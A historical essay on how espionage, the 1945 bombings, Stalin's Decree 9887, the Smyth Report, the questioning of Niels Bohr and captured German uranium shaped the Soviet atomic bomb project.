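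Reports that arrived in early 1945 warned of plutonium's spontaneous fission, which rules out the simpler kind of bomb for plutonium. Holloway calls this "totally new" to the Soviet side. Moscow cabled its New York station on 10 April 1945 that Fuchs's latest material was "of great value". The cable singled out the explosive method of setting off the bomb and the information about separating isotopes with magnets, a subject the station had not reported on before.

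The warning about plutonium was probably the most useful thing the spies sent. The Americans discovered the problem only in 1944, when they first measured plutonium made in a reactor. The Soviet Union had no reactor until December 1946. Without the spies, Khariton's designers might have spent a year or more on a bomb that could not work, and begun on implosion only after they measured their own plutonium and found the mistake. Whether this would have delayed the test depends on how long they had to wait for the plutonium anyway.

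### Who was allowed to know

Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. He proposed promising lines of research and suggested ideas in meetings and seminars, and the physicists did the calculations and experiments themselves. Some of them believed that another secret Soviet group was working on the same problems, while others credited his brilliance. A biography by his former deputy Igor Golovin emphasizes Kurchatov's scientific intuition, which Holloway now attributes largely to detailed knowledge of what the Americans were doing.

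Kurchatov could show intelligence papers to his deputies if Mikhail Pervukhin, the government official who monitored the project, gave permission. According to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Khariton, Kikoin, the metallurgist Andrei Bochvar and Lev Artsimovich, who worked on separating isotopes with magnets, were all well informed. Kurchatov needed them because no one physicist could judge reports on metallurgy, chemistry and bomb design.

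Because of this secrecy, people repeated work whose answer their chief already had. But Soviet leaders feared disinformation, and a calculation by someone who had never seen the stolen result was a good way to check it. Kovalchuk and colleagues even write that the intelligence would have been useless without such proof. The secrecy also makes the spies' contribution hard to measure. A physicist who had solved a problem himself could not tell that someone had steered him towards it, and many learned the truth only around 1990, after decades in which the Soviet authorities had dismissed talk of Fuchs as imperialist propaganda.

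From September 1945 a new office, Bureau No. 2, attached to the Special Committee, translated incoming documents and prepared them for the scientists. The Wilson Center notes that Stalin had demanded more espionage against the American programme in a decree the previous month, after years in which several agencies had shared foreign intelligence work. The bureau was set up rather late. At the end of 1945 an American courier defected to the FBI, and the KGB shut down many of its networks in the United States. By 1947 Moscow was complaining that it had fewer opportunities to gather atomic intelligence because Hall, Greenglass and "Godsend" had moved to other jobs. Fuchs was still reporting from Britain, but much of the bureau's material must have dated from the war.

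In his 1994 memoirs, Pavel Sudoplatov, the head of the bureau, made the disputed claim that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and the physicists Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Niels Bohr had helped Soviet intelligence. Russian intelligence replied that Sudoplatov had dealt with atomic matters for only about a year, until October 1946, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1994). In another report, FAS called his story about Bohr provably false. Haynes finds that Oppenheimer rebuffed every known Soviet approach, and a KGB source in Berkeley eventually told Moscow that Oppenheimer had become hostile.

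### Why it mattered that the spies agreed

Fuchs (a senior theorist), Hall (a junior physicist) and Greenglass (a machinist) all described the same bomb, and none of them seems to have known about the others. This made their reports more credible than a single agent's, since one agent might be lying, exaggerating or working for the other side. Hall probably reported on implosion first, and Kurchatov could check his account against Fuchs's a few months later.

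Suppose, as a made-up example, that Beria thought each man had a one in four chance of being an American plant. If those chances were independent, the chance that all three were plants would be one in 64. But a careful deception would plant all three together, so the true chance depends on how separate they were. The KGB, short of couriers, carelessly sent Gold to collect from both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip. If the Americans had turned Gold, they could have tampered with the material from both. Hall was the better check because he used other couriers. Gold's trip also led the FBI from Fuchs to Greenglass in 1950, and from there to the Rosenbergs.

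Even if the spies were honest, their agreement could prove only that the Americans were building such a bomb, not that it would work. Nobody at Los Alamos knew that until the test on 16 July 1945. A suspicious leader could believe all three men and still think the Americans were wasting their money, a doubt that only the explosions of that summer removed.

### What the spies could not send

Haynes argues that espionage let the Soviet Union avoid the Americans' dead ends and finish with a fraction of the time, money and manpower. The claim about dead ends is convincing, at least for plutonium, but the claimed savings are hard to reconcile with the figures. Holloway cites official data for 1951 that show more than 600,000 people involved in the Soviet programme, against 130,000 at the Manhattan Project's peak. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Soviet programme had grown since its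 first test, but about half of its people were prospecting for uranium or mining it, which espionage could not do for them.

Industrial skill was also hard to pass on through documents. A document can specify how pure a material has to be without teaching a factory to make it that pure or training the workers who run the process. Wellerstein explains that Groves and the better-informed generals relied on this. They thought secrecy could not hide the laws of physics but could delay a rival by forcing it to relearn many small tricks of the trade. Wellerstein adds that spies gave the Soviets some information on how to produce fissile material, but the Soviets had to work out most of it themselves.

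The known spies were also poorly placed to help much with producing fissile material. Four of them worked at Los Alamos, which had received only 4% of the American bomb project's money. Fuchs, McNutt and Koval knew about parts of the uranium plants, but none of the spies identified so far worked at Hanford, where the Americans made their plutonium. Kurchatov therefore probably had a fuller account of the plutonium bomb than of the reactors and chemical plants he needed to make the plutonium.

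## August 1945: the bombings and Stalin's decree

The Potsdam conference, where Stalin, Truman and Churchill discussed the future of Europe, opened on 17 July 1945, the day after the Trinity test. Soviet agents had warned of a July test with an expected force equal to 5,000 tons of TNT, and their warning was summarised for Beria. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Stalin apparently received this information just before he left for Potsdam, although that isn't certain.

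The expected force was about a quarter of the real one. A bomb of the same type exploded over Nagasaki with a force of 21,000 tons of TNT, according to Gateway to Russia's *How the USSR reacted to the atomic bombings of Japan*. The spies may have passed on what the Americans themselves expected, since Groves (1945) called the test "successful beyond the most optimistic expectations" in a memorandum to Secretary of War Henry Stimson.

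It is less clear whether Stalin knew at Potsdam that the test had worked. Shamberg writes in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that Soviet intelligence told Stalin of the success, but cites no document. Holloway has seen no good evidence of when Stalin learned of it, and his position seems safer.

### Truman's remark at Potsdam

Stimson and a committee he had set up to consider the bomb's consequences wanted Truman to tell Stalin about it. Truman, Churchill and U.S. Secretary of State James Byrnes opposed this until they heard the result of the test. According to an extract from Stimson's diary published by the U.S. State Department, Churchill then no longer minded telling the Russians and was inclined to use the bomb as an argument in the negotiations.

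At about 7:30 p.m. on 24 July, Truman walked over to Stalin during a break, leaving his interpreter behind to make the conversation look casual. He said the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not mention that it was atomic.

The witnesses disagree about Stalin's reply. Truman and Byrnes recalled him saying that he was glad and hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, heard only "thank you", and Stalin's interpreter, who translated the exchange, remembered only a nod. Churchill remembered a smile, according to *The Spectator* (1959). In his memoirs, Molotov places himself in the conversation, but nobody else saw him there, as Gordin points out in *How Much Did Stalin Know?*. Byrnes concluded that Stalin hadn't grasped the importance of the news, and still thought so in 1958.

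Marshal Georgy Zhukov recalled that on the evening of Truman's private hint, Stalin took Molotov aside and said they must talk to Kurchatov about speeding up the work. In *Soviet Atomic Program*'s version, Stalin added that the Americans wanted to "raise the price". Molotov and the diplomat Andrei Gromyko recorded similar remarks. Gordin concludes that Truman appears to have accelerated the Soviet project. If so, the push came from the hint, almost two weeks before Hiroshima.

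The evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from memoirs by people who had an interest in showing that Truman had not caught Stalin off guard. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, mentions a Russian historian who claimed to have overheard Stalin order the acceleration. Peierls gave the story little weight because the historian's book contained many serious errors. *Soviet Atomic Program* says that the government stepped up the work immediately after Potsdam, but its example is an engineering council under Boris Vannikov, who had no such role until the decree of 20 August.

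Stalin's military plans are a better guide to what he expected of the bomb. The Allies had promised him territory and rights in the Far East if he joined the war against Japan, and he would lose them if Japan surrendered first. A Soviet general's memoir suggests that Stalin told the chief of the general staff about the new American bomb, but according to Holloway the army did not bring forward its attack. Either Stalin doubted that the bomb would end the war or he didn't expect the Americans to use it so soon.

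### From Hiroshima to the decree

After Hiroshima, Stalin brought forward the Soviet attack on Japan. Holloway says that Stalin had set it for 10 August but moved it up by 48 hours because he feared the war would end without him. The original date was even later according to American Heritage's account of Truman's diary, in which Stalin told Truman on 17 July that he would enter the war on 15 August.

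On 7 August Molotov told the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, that Americans could keep a secret when they wanted to. Harriman noticed "something like a smirk" and later decided that only the test's success had surprised the Soviet leaders.

Harriman saw Stalin the next evening. The American record of their talk, reproduced in the Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?*, is one of the few accounts of Stalin's views written that week. Stalin thought the Japanese were looking for a pretext to install a government that could surrender, and that the bomb might provide one. He said Soviet scientists had told him the problem was very difficult and had tried to solve it without success. He added that if the Germans had found the answer, Hitler would never have surrendered. Stalin remarked that the work must have been very expensive, and Harriman told him it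 had required enormous installations and more than two billion dollars.

Stalin was talking to a rival's ambassador and had good reason to hide his laboratory and his spies, so his claim that Soviet scientists had failed is weak evidence of their progress. His comments on Japan and Hitler are more revealing, because he had much less to gain by pretending. In both cases he linked the bomb to whether a government would have to surrender.

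### Decree 9887, clause by clause

On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed order number 9887 of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945). Clause 1 created the Special Committee and named its nine members. Beria chaired it, and Kurchatov and Kapitsa were the only scientists. Among the other members, Georgy Malenkov ran the Communist Party's apparatus and Nikolai Voznesensky ran Gosplan, the state planning agency. Vannikov had been in charge of munitions during the war, and Pervukhin had monitored the uranium work since 1943. Avraamy Zavenyagin, Beria's deputy at the interior ministry, had directed construction of the Norilsk mining complex in the Arctic. The committee's secretary, V. A. Makhnev, was a police general.

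During the war, Kurchatov had waited for lathes because nobody had submitted the right forms. The officials on the new committee controlled the party, the economic plan, much of the arms industry and the prison camps, and few people outside it could delay its work.

Under clause 2 the committee supervised everything from research to the production of a bomb, including prospecting for uranium at home and exploiting deposits abroad, "in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, and other countries". Stalin thus claimed foreign ore for the project from its first day, before he knew how much there was. Clause 3 set up a Technical Council under Vannikov to examine research plans and designs before they reached the committee. Eight of its eleven members were scientists or engineers, including Kurchatov, Khariton and Ioffe.

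Clause 4 established the First Main Directorate to manage the institutes and factories. Clause 10 put Vannikov in charge of it and released him from the munitions ministry. His deputies included specialists in security, geology and chemicals. Clauses 5 and 6 required the committee to draw up a plan for Stalin's approval. They also allowed it to issue orders that other ministries had to obey and to take any question needing a government decision straight to Stalin.

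The financial clauses removed the usual limits on spending. Soviet ministries normally had to compete for a share of Gosplan's plan. Under clause 7, the Special Committee itself decided how much money, labour and material the Directorate needed, and Gosplan had to enter the result under "Special Expenditures". Clause 8 created an office inside Gosplan to help, headed by an official whom Stalin freed from all other duties. Clause 9 put the whole cost under the same vague heading in the national budget and had the State Bank finance construction. It also excused the Directorate's institutes and factories from registering their staff with the financial authorities, so officials outside the project could not easily find out how many people it employed.

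Clause 11 barred any organisation or person from interfering in the Directorate's work or asking about it without special permission from the State Defence Committee. Clause 12 gave the Special Committee ten days to propose which laboratories, design offices and factories the Directorate should take over.

In clause 13 of the decree, Stalin told Beria to organise foreign intelligence work to obtain "more complete technical and economic information about the uranium industry and about atomic bombs". He also put Beria in charge of all intelligence work on the subject, including that of the military intelligence service, which had run its own agents. The typed original has handwritten words in this clause and several others. Shamberg thinks these words were added by hand because the leaders didn't trust their typists.

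The demonstration therefore increased Soviet demand for espionage and made the old reports more useful. It also made them more credible, because agents who had described a plutonium bomb and its coming test had evidently told the truth. The request for information about the uranium industry covered the subject on which the spies had sent least. Many of the KGB's American networks closed within months, so Moscow got less new material than Stalin had asked for.

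The decree left open how much power the scientists would have. Kovalchuk and colleagues quote the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who said that no government had ever given scientists such complete control. In his view, Kurchatov explained what the project needed and Beria turned this into orders. But Kapitsa, who sat on the committee, wrote to Stalin on 25 November 1945 that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score, and that the officials treated scientists as subordinates. He suggested attaching leading scientists to senior officials as "scientific commissars" to make sure the officials' decisions were scientifically sound. He also asked to resign, and left the committee the next month. Kurchatov did influence technical choices, but only as long as he had Beria's support.

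### The meeting of January 1946

Kurchatov met Stalin, Molotov and Beria in the Kremlin on 25 January 1946, from 7:30 to 8:30 p.m. Kurchatov's notes exist in two English versions. According to both, Stalin said that small-scale work was not worth the time and effort. He wanted the project done broadly, "on a Russian scale", and promised the utmost help. He told Kurchatov not to look for cheap ways and to make the fullest use of Germany's people, equipment and factories.

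The two translations contradict each other on one point. In *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov … and Stalin* (1946), Stalin wanted the work done quickly and in a crude, basic way. In *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov* (1946), he said it was not necessary to work quickly and crudely. The first version is more plausible, because it is followed by a remark that all great inventions, such as the steam locomotive, were crude at first. It also fits the pressure on Khariton to build a bomb quickly.

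Stalin also worried that Soviet scientists lived badly and were too modest to notice. He said the state had suffered greatly but could still let several thousand people live well and several thousand live "better than very well", with country houses and cars. The notes also record his doubts about whether Ioffe, Kapitsa and two other leading physicists were working for the good of the country.

Kurchatov had to write down everything that would speed up the work. Stalin was evidently still enlarging the project five months after the decree, which had authorized unlimited spending but specified no amount.

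### What had persuaded him?

Spies and scientists had been telling the Soviet leaders since 1941 that a bomb was possible. The explosions proved it, and there is some reason to think this mattered, because the leaders had suspected a deception or a waste of money and Soviet scientists had stressed the difficulty. But if Stalin believed what Truman told him on 24 July, he would have known from then that the Americans had a working weapon, and no known order from the next two weeks substantially changed the Soviet project.

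That silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because Stalin was in Germany for part of the time and a decree creating two new agencies takes time to draft. He signed the decree 27 days after Truman's remark and 14 days after Hiroshima, and either event could have prompted it. The date of the Soviet attack on Japan is better evidence, because Stalin could change it with a single order, and he did so after Hiroshima but not after Potsdam.

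Perhaps the size of the explosions impressed Stalin. The spies had predicted a much weaker bomb, and Holloway says the weapon proved more destructive than the Soviet leaders had anticipated. Gateway to Russia also reports that they had not understood its scale. It quotes Stalin's daughter, Svetlana Alliluyeva, who was at his country house at the time and found everyone so preoccupied with the bombings that he paid her little attention. Her story shows that the news absorbed him, but not whether the bomb's power was the reason. Neither Holloway nor Gateway to Russia quotes Stalin on the bomb's power.

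There is better evidence that Stalin was moved by what the United States could gain from being the only country with the bomb. According to Holloway's book, as Peierls summarises it in The New York Review of Books, Stalin told Gromyko he was afraid the Americans would use their monopoly to impose a post-war settlement. This agrees with the remarks reported from Potsdam and with what Stalin told Harriman about Japan. The fear had some basis, since Churchill had wanted to use the bomb as leverage in the negotiations and Byrnes hoped to put pressure on Moscow with it.

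Kovalchuk and colleagues give a more dramatic account, in which Soviet leaders realised that their country would probably be the next target. They mention American plans to bomb the Soviet Union in 1950, which can hardly explain a decision in August 1945. Stalin's conduct does not suggest that he expected an early attack. He began converting industry to peacetime production in May and June 1945 and went on demobilising until 1947. He was also preparing to land troops on the Japanese island of Hokkaido on 24 August. He dropped the plan, but Radchenko argues in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?* that the bomb was not the reason. Stalin seems to have feared American bargaining power far more than an American air raid.

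The decision to build a hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon, is a useful comparison. In 1948 Fuchs gave Moscow information on American ideas for such a bomb, and the Soviet government set up two groups to study it. In the summer of 1949 the physicists told Beria that the bomb was probably possible and recommended going ahead. According to Holloway, Beria did nothing. At the end of January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would build one. Before the end of February Stalin received two decrees and signed them at once. In his covering letter, Beria argued that the weapon would be difficult and expensive, but that the Soviet Union needed it because the Americans would have it.

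Nobody had yet shown that a hydrogen bomb could work when Stalin made his decision in 1950, so a rival's public commitment was enough to move him without proof that one was possible. The two cases are not quite alike, because in the summer of 1949 Beria was busy with the first atomic test and by 1950 he had people to spare. By then Stalin also had good reason to trust his physicists, which he had lacked in 1945. Still, the 1950 decision suggests that a government can be spurred as much by what its rival will soon have as by evidence that a weapon can be built. In August 1945 Stalin received both kinds of news at once.

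### How far the demonstration can be isolated

The end of the war also freed managers and factories that the Soviet Union could not have spared earlier. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, five days before the decree. Vannikov came from munitions, and Shamberg records that his old ministry gave the Directorate a plant at Elektrostal near Moscow, a machine works in Moscow and a design institute in Leningrad.

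Peace freed the resources for a crash programme, but it doesn't explain why Stalin chose to spend them on a bomb when his ruined country needed housing and food. In May, with Germany beaten or nearly beaten, Beria and Kurchatov had asked for only about 400 more people. The end of the short campaign against Japan can explain little of the change since then.

The programme was also growing before Hiroshima. In April 1945 Kurchatov reported to Beria on two kinds of reactor, a diffusion plant and the design of a bomb. That spring his laboratory began developing a reactor to produce plutonium, and in the summer he chose its type, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues. This work would have continued without the bombings, so it can't be attributed to the demonstration. The bombings changed the programme's scale. Building a production reactor required mines, factories and tens of thousands of builders,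 which a laboratory couldn't supply.

The effects of the test, the bombings and the publicity that followed can't be separated, because all three came within a month. Even the Smyth Report appeared eight days before the decree. We can estimate only very roughly how much later Stalin would have acted if Washington had tested the bomb and kept its success secret. Fuchs and Hall would still have told Moscow that it worked. If Stalin had believed them, he might have ordered a crash programme within months, as soldiers and factories became free. If he had treated their reports as he treated the early ones on the hydrogen bomb, he might have waited about two years.

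That range, from a few months to about two years, rests on a single imperfect comparison and applies only to the delay in the order. The bomb test would probably have been delayed somewhat less, because Kurchatov's group would have kept designing reactors and looking for uranium in the meantime.

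## The Smyth Report and its Soviet readers

The United States published the Smyth Report, a book-length account of how it had made the bomb, eight days before Stalin signed his decree. President Truman approved the release on 9 August 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, and newspapers could print the contents from 12 August. Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that he can think of no historical parallel to the release. The report's author, Henry DeWolf Smyth, chaired the physics department at Princeton and had worked on reactors for the Manhattan Project. He suggested a public report early in 1944, and Groves asked him to write it that April.

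The two men had different reasons for wanting it. In the report, officially titled *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth (1945) argued that citizens were responsible for national policy and could not act wisely without information. He did not expect the average citizen to follow the physics, so he wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain it to everyone else. In a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011), he added that the people should debate the questions the bomb raised and decide them through their elected representatives.

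Groves wanted the Smyth Report to control what people said about the project, because thousands of scientists and engineers knew part of the story and reporters would soon be questioning them. Project staff could freely discuss anything in the report, but Groves warned in his foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, could not at first understand why the Americans wanted to publish the report. After talking to Groves, he accepted that it might be necessary to protect the essential facts.

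### What the censors let through

Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, agreed on written rules for what the report could contain. A fact first had to be useful, either because readers needed it to understand the project or because it would help American scientists in their work. It also had to be reasonably harmless, which it could be in any of four ways:

- Competent scientists already knew it.
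- They could deduce or guess it from what they knew, combined with the knowledge that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making atomic bombs.
- A group of 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

The second test allowed for the demonstration effect, since the censors saw little point in hiding what scientists could infer from the bomb's success.

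The last test measured a secret by how long a follower would need to discover it independently. The test was sensible, but the censors applied it to one fact at a time, while a reader got all the facts together. If twenty facts each took a group a year to discover, twenty groups could find them all in one year, but a single group would need twenty. A country with few physicists therefore gained more from the report than the test suggests. The test also left out the time a follower might waste on methods that did not work.

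In April 1945 Smyth explained to Oppenheimer how Groves wanted the rules applied. Nuclear physics could stay. The report could state the general problem of designing the weapon but not the approaches to solving it. Groves also wanted to leave out the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because the average scientist could hardly repeat that work without supplies he couldn't get. Smyth admitted he wasn't entirely clear how to apply this.

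The report's table of contents alone showed that the Americans had pursued both plutonium and enriched uranium, and which processes they had built on an industrial scale. Three chapters covered the reactor work in Chicago and the production of plutonium. Another three covered the separation of uranium isotopes, including one on gaseous diffusion and one on the electromagnetic method, which separates isotopes with magnets. Only one chapter dealt with the bomb itself.

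The report also showed the order of the work. Smyth described progress up to December 1941, the state of the plutonium problem in February 1943 and what had happened by June 1945, so a planner in Moscow could work out roughly how long each stage had taken. He explained that the Americans had started with a chain reaction in a reactor because they needed to convince the military and the more sceptical scientists that the idea was not a fantasy. After Hiroshima, Soviet scientists no longer needed a reactor as proof, but they still needed one to produce plutonium.

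The Smyth Report did not explain implosion, and it gave little help with purifying uranium, extracting plutonium from used fuel or working the metal. Secret intelligence contained much more about the weapon, but it too contained little about the production plants.

### A book from the railway publishers

The Soviet government had a Russian translation of the report typeset by mid-November 1945. The state railway publishing house in Moscow issued about 30,000 copies on 30 January 1946 as *Atomnaia energiia dlia voennykh tselei* (Smyth, 1946). That was at least thirty copies for every person who had been working on the Soviet project a year earlier, so the government evidently wanted readers well beyond Kurchatov's laboratory.

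This wide circulation was probably the book's main advantage over the spies' reports. Kurchatov hid the intelligence papers even from most of his physicists, but an engineer newly transferred from a munitions factory could read the Smyth Report, learn what the Americans had built and discuss it with colleagues at other institutes. Kurchatov could also cite the book when he proposed an idea he had first seen in a stolen document, which would have helped him hide his sources.

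In *The Gulag Archipelago*, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalls having a copy of the Smyth Report for two nights in a prison camp and later lecturing on it to a scientific society that met in Cell 75 of Butyrka prison. The society's president was the biologist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, an expert on the effects of radiation. He had been in prison for a year and knew nothing about the bomb, yet he filled some of the gaps in Solzhenitsyn's account. Wellerstein notes that historians treat the memoir with caution. If the story is true, it illustrates the censors' second test, because a competent scientist who had heard only the outline could work out some of the rest.

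The best evidence of how carefully Soviet translators read the report comes from Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who examined the Russian edition in 1948. The US Army had printed about 1,000 copies for the report's release in August 1945, and Princeton University Press published a tidier edition in September. Before the Princeton edition appeared, Groves removed a sentence about "poisoning" in the Hanford reactors. Some fission products absorb neutrons, and as they build up they can slow or stop the chain reaction. Smyth had written in the deleted sentence that an unforeseen effect of this kind very nearly prevented the reactors from operating.

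The Russian translators claimed to have worked mainly from the Princeton edition, and Kramish found signs that they had. But their text included, word for word, the sentence deleted from that edition. They must have compared the two American versions, so the deletion probably drew attention to what Groves wanted to hide. Kramish concluded that the information "most certainly has been compromised". The deletion had little chance of working anyway. A reader of the Nuclear Secrecy Blog found the sentence in the British edition of 1945 and in an American government reprint of 1947.

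Kramish's comparison does not show how much time the sentence saved, since a translator may restore a line without any engineer acting on it. But the men who planned the Soviet reactors were already interested in the problem in November 1945, when they sent someone to Copenhagen to ask about it. Holloway's book also describes several cases in which Soviet scientists consulted the Smyth Report when they ran into difficulties, although they may have found some of the answers elsewhere too.

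### The questioning of Niels Bohr

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had helped explain fission, spent part of the war at Los Alamos and returned to Copenhagen in 1945. He favoured international control of atomic energy and an open exchange of science, and Beria hoped this would make him willing to talk. In November Beria sent a small group to Denmark on the pretext of looking for Soviet scientific equipment that the Germans had taken.

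Yakov Terletsky, who questioned Bohr, was a Moscow physicist who had joined Beria's staff in September to supervise translations of stolen reports. He was a theorist with no experience of nuclear physics. Four leading atomic physicists gave him a 90-minute lecture and a list of questions to memorize, according to the historian Alexei Kojevnikov, whose account FAS published. Wellerstein (2012), in *What Bohr told Beria*, thinks a novice suited Beria's purpose because an expert might have revealed how much the Soviet side already knew.

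Bohr had told Danish and British intelligence about the approach before he agreed to meet Terletsky. Thomas Powers writes in The New York Review of Books that on 14 November one of Bohr's sons, Aage, sat in on the conversation while another listened from the next room. Aage's presence embarrassed Terletsky, who pretended to be asking on behalf of Bohr's old friend Kapitsa. Terletsky finished his 22 questions at a second meeting two days later, and Bohr gave him a copy of the Smyth Report as a parting gift.

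Sudoplatov later gave a dramatic version of this visit in his disputed memoirs. He said the first Soviet reactor failed to start in the spring of 1946, and that Bohr pointed to a place on a drawing and said, "That's the trouble spot." Kojevnikov shows this cannot be right. Terletsky met Bohr in November 1945, when the Soviet Union had only small amounts of uranium and graphite for measurements, and construction of the reactor building did not finish until June 1946. Terletsky mentions no drawing in his own account.

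The article *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II*, which reprints the questions and answers, makes a more serious version of the claim. It argues that the interview gave the NKVD, Beria's security ministry, technical information it needed for the bomb, on uranium enrichment and on the moderator, the substance that slows neutrons in a reactor. The transcript does not support this well. Bohr said that American reactors used graphite, but the Smyth Report had already described the graphite reactors, and Kurchatov had chosen the type of his own production reactor that summer. On enrichment, Bohr used an invented example to explain how one separation process could feed another, a combination Smyth had already described, and said he did not know for certain what the Americans did.

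According to *The Interrogation of Niels Bohr* (1945), Bohr first said that scientists in all countries knew the theory of obtaining uranium-235 and that the war had added nothing fundamentally new to it. He confirmed that the Americans used both diffusion and the electromagnetic method. Terletsky then asked how many neutrons each fission released, which matters for calculating critical mass. Bohr said "more than 2" and refused to be more exact. The Smyth Report had put the figure between one and three, and everyone knew that the bomb had worked, so Wellerstein judges that Bohr went at most slightly further than the report. Bohr's reply on reactor poisoning was confused.

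Wellerstein checks only some of Bohr's answers. The unchecked ones include a long explanation that a reactor can be controlled because some neutrons appear slightly after fission. The Smyth Report has an appendix on these delayed neutrons. The unchecked answers also include a rumour about how often the Americans removed plutonium from their reactors. This may have gone beyond the published account, but Bohr called it unconfirmed hearsay.

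Some of Bohr's answers would have harmed the Soviet project if anyone in Moscow had relied on them. When Terletsky asked about spontaneous fission in uranium and plutonium, Bohr replied that it was too rare to matter. For plutonium, this contradicted the warning spies had sent earlier that year. Terletsky also seems to have asked whether the bomb compressed its material. Bohr said there was no need for that, though he had helped settle a dispute at Los Alamos about the implosion bomb. He may have misunderstood the question, which is hard to follow in translation. Both answers make it hard to believe that Bohr was trying to give Moscow the secret of the plutonium bomb.

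The main evidence on the other side is Kurchatov's written evaluation, which Beria attached to his memo to Stalin about the mission. Kurchatov divided the questions into those on the main directions of the work and those on physical data, and said that only the first group had received definite answers. He added that the reply on uranium-235 had completely satisfied Kikoin, who ran isotope separation. He also called one remark about using uranium in the bomb important and recommended that three theorists analyse it (Kurchatov 1945).

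Wellerstein suspects that Kurchatov was trying to please Beria. That is plausible, but Kikoin may have had a better reason to be satisfied. The Soviets had grounds to wonder whether an official American book was meant to mislead them, and a famous scientist who had been at Los Alamos now confirmed its account of the uranium plants. His confirmation was modestly useful even if he added nothing new, since the spies had already described the same methods.

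Powers says Terletsky died believing he had scored an intelligence coup. But Kojevnikov, who interviewed him shortly before his death, reports that Terletsky soon read the Smyth Report and other documents and decided that Bohr had told him nothing particularly new. Kojevnikov's account is closer to the source, but it is less reliable where he suggests that the Smyth Report was new to the Soviets. The Russian translation was already typeset, so the book was probably new only to Terletsky.

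### Was the outline the real secret?

Bohr thought the Americans had few secrets left. A week before Terletsky's visit, the British diplomat Roger Makins told Groves that Bohr believed the only American advantage was in production and production experience. Groves largely agreed, which was why he had been willing to publish the physics.

His critics thought he had protected the wrong thing. Some argued at the time that the broad picture was the valuable secret, because anyone who started with it would discover the details along the way. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the new US Atomic Energy Commission, called the publication "a serious breach of security". The French nuclear scientist Bertrand Goldschmidt later said that nothing is more important in a large research programme than knowing in advance which approaches can succeed, even if one knows only the basic principles.

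Groves replied that rivals would soon have learned the outline from the newspapers. He was probably right that it could not have stayed secret for long, because the project had employed too many people and the press was eager for the story. When Bohr lectured to Danish engineers in early October 1945, newspapers described his talk as a release of secret information. But the Smyth Report had already freed scientists to speak, so the lecture is not evidence of how much they would have said without it. Goldschmidt praised the report's value to a follower but still thought it wise to publish, because he expected complete silence to lead to leaks and careless disclosures.

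Groves's decision to publish the Smyth Report helped the Soviet Union less than critics feared, because Kurchatov already had the outline from spies, in more detail than Smyth could print. Groves did not know this. The report did give Kurchatov a text with the authority of the American government that he could share with people who were not allowed to see the intelligence.

The report's critics were less convincing when they said that the details would follow, because the report could not supply very pure graphite or uranium by the ton.

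## 1945 to 1949: finding uranium and building the reactors

The project gained money and authority from Stalin's decree of August 1945, but it still needed uranium. The first test came 48 months later, and the dates of the main steps show how the project spent that time.

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Stalin's decree | 20 August 1945 | |
| First chain reaction, in the experimental reactor F-1 | 25 December 1946 | 16 |
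| First chain reaction in a production reactor | 10 June 1948 | 17½ |
| First plutonium metal | mid-April 1949 | 10 |
| Test of RDS-1 | 29 August 1949 | 4½ |

The plutonium parts for the bomb were not ready until early August 1949, a few weeks before the test. The test date therefore depended on plutonium production almost to the end, and anything that brought in uranium or got a reactor running sooner could bring the test forward.

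### The German uranium

In May 1945 Kurchatov reported that his laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000). He needed about 50 tons of uranium metal for an experimental reactor. A little uranium had come from the United States, where Soviet buyers ordered it in 1943 through Lend-Lease, the American wartime aid scheme. Groves allowed the order because a refusal might have hinted at the American project, and because he hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory.

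Germany had far more uranium. Beria sent search teams there in the spring of 1945, and nearly 40 Soviet atomic scientists went with them or followed. Laboratory No. 2 had fewer than 100 staff at the time, so Oleynikov thinks the search must have stopped almost all work in Moscow for about two months.

Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, dressed as secret-police colonels, searched Berlin more or less at random. At a factory that had made gas masks, a bookkeeper pointed Kikoin to a building where people had experimented with uranium. The factory's records showed that a trading firm had shipped several hundred tons of it. Kikoin had one of the firm's managers arrested, and after a night with military counterintelligence the man named a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name, and the two physicists found nothing in the first nine. In the tenth, Neustadt am Glewe, they found more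 than 100 tons of uranium oxide in a tannery warehouse, in barrels next to the lead used for tanning. Meanwhile another team had found nearly 100 tons at a plant of the Auer company in Oranienburg, north of Berlin.

Accounts differ on how much uranium the teams brought home. Holloway and Shamberg both mention about 100 tons, but in 1946 Kurchatov wrote that it was 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds. His figure is probably the better one, since he was waiting for the material and wrote only a year later. The experimental reactor took about 45 tons of uranium and the first production reactor between 120 and 150. Allowing for the oxygen in the oxide, 100 tons would have filled the experimental reactor and part of the production reactor, while 300 tons would have filled both.

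### Why Groves could not corner the supply

Groves tried hard to keep uranium out of Soviet hands. The Americans bought up ore abroad and removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany about to pass to Soviet control. The CIA officer Henry Lowenhaupt recalled in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that they also bombed the Auer plant at Oranienburg, which had made uranium metal for the German project. The oxide that the Soviet team found there had survived the bombing. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States controlled 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, another possible nuclear fuel.

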